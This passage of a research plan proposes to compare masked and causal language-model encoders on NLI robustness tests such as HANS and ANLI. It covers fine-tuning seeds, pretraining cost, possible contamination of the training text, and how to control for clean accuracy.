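| New models | Five MLM and five CLM models with 150M parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds |
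| Fine-tuning data | All of MNLI, with ANLI's training data added in a separate run |
| Fine-tuning length | Tests after one, three and six epochs |
| Attention | Bidirectional for MLM models; both patterns for CLM models, with the last token's vector under causal attention |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 20 for each released model, 10 for each new one |
| Test sets | HANS, the NLI stress tests, ANLI, and word-substitution attacks run separately on each model |

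Twenty seeds are enough to detect moderate differences on HANS. With the variation that Bhargava and colleagues measured for BERT-base, a gap of about 2.5 points in the overall score would be twice its standard error, though the gap would have to be larger on the non-entailed overlap examples. Testing after several lengths of fine-tuning matters because longer fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's reliance on word overlap.

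The new models are needed because varying the fine-tuning seed doesn't capture the variation between pretraining runs. Training them would also be practical. Ettin's longest pretraining run took about 40 days on four H100 GPUs. Training a 150M-parameter model on 100 billion tokens should therefore take less than three days on the same machine, and training all ten should take less than a month.

HANS and the stress tests would be the fairest of these tests, since they put neither kind of model at a disadvantage. ANLI might favour the CLM models, because its writers tried to produce examples that BERT and RoBERTa would get wrong, and an MLM encoder may share some of their weaknesses. Ettin's training text includes about 17 billion tokens from the Flan collection of instruction data, which may contain examples from old NLI datasets. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, so this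 needn't favour either of them, but researchers should search it for ANLI and MNLI examples before running the tests.

The encoders would start with higher clean accuracy, which might by itself explain a higher HANS score. Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints from the training of each Ettin model, so one could control for this by choosing an earlier 400M encoder that matches the finished decoder's 88.2% on MNLI and comparing the two on the hard sets. The earlier encoder would have had less training, which could itself affect robustness, so the comparison should also include the finished encoder. If both encoders beat the decoder on HANS, clean accuracy alone would not explain their advantage. Testing a masked model pretrained with causal attention could then show whether the advantage comes from the objective or from reading in both directions.
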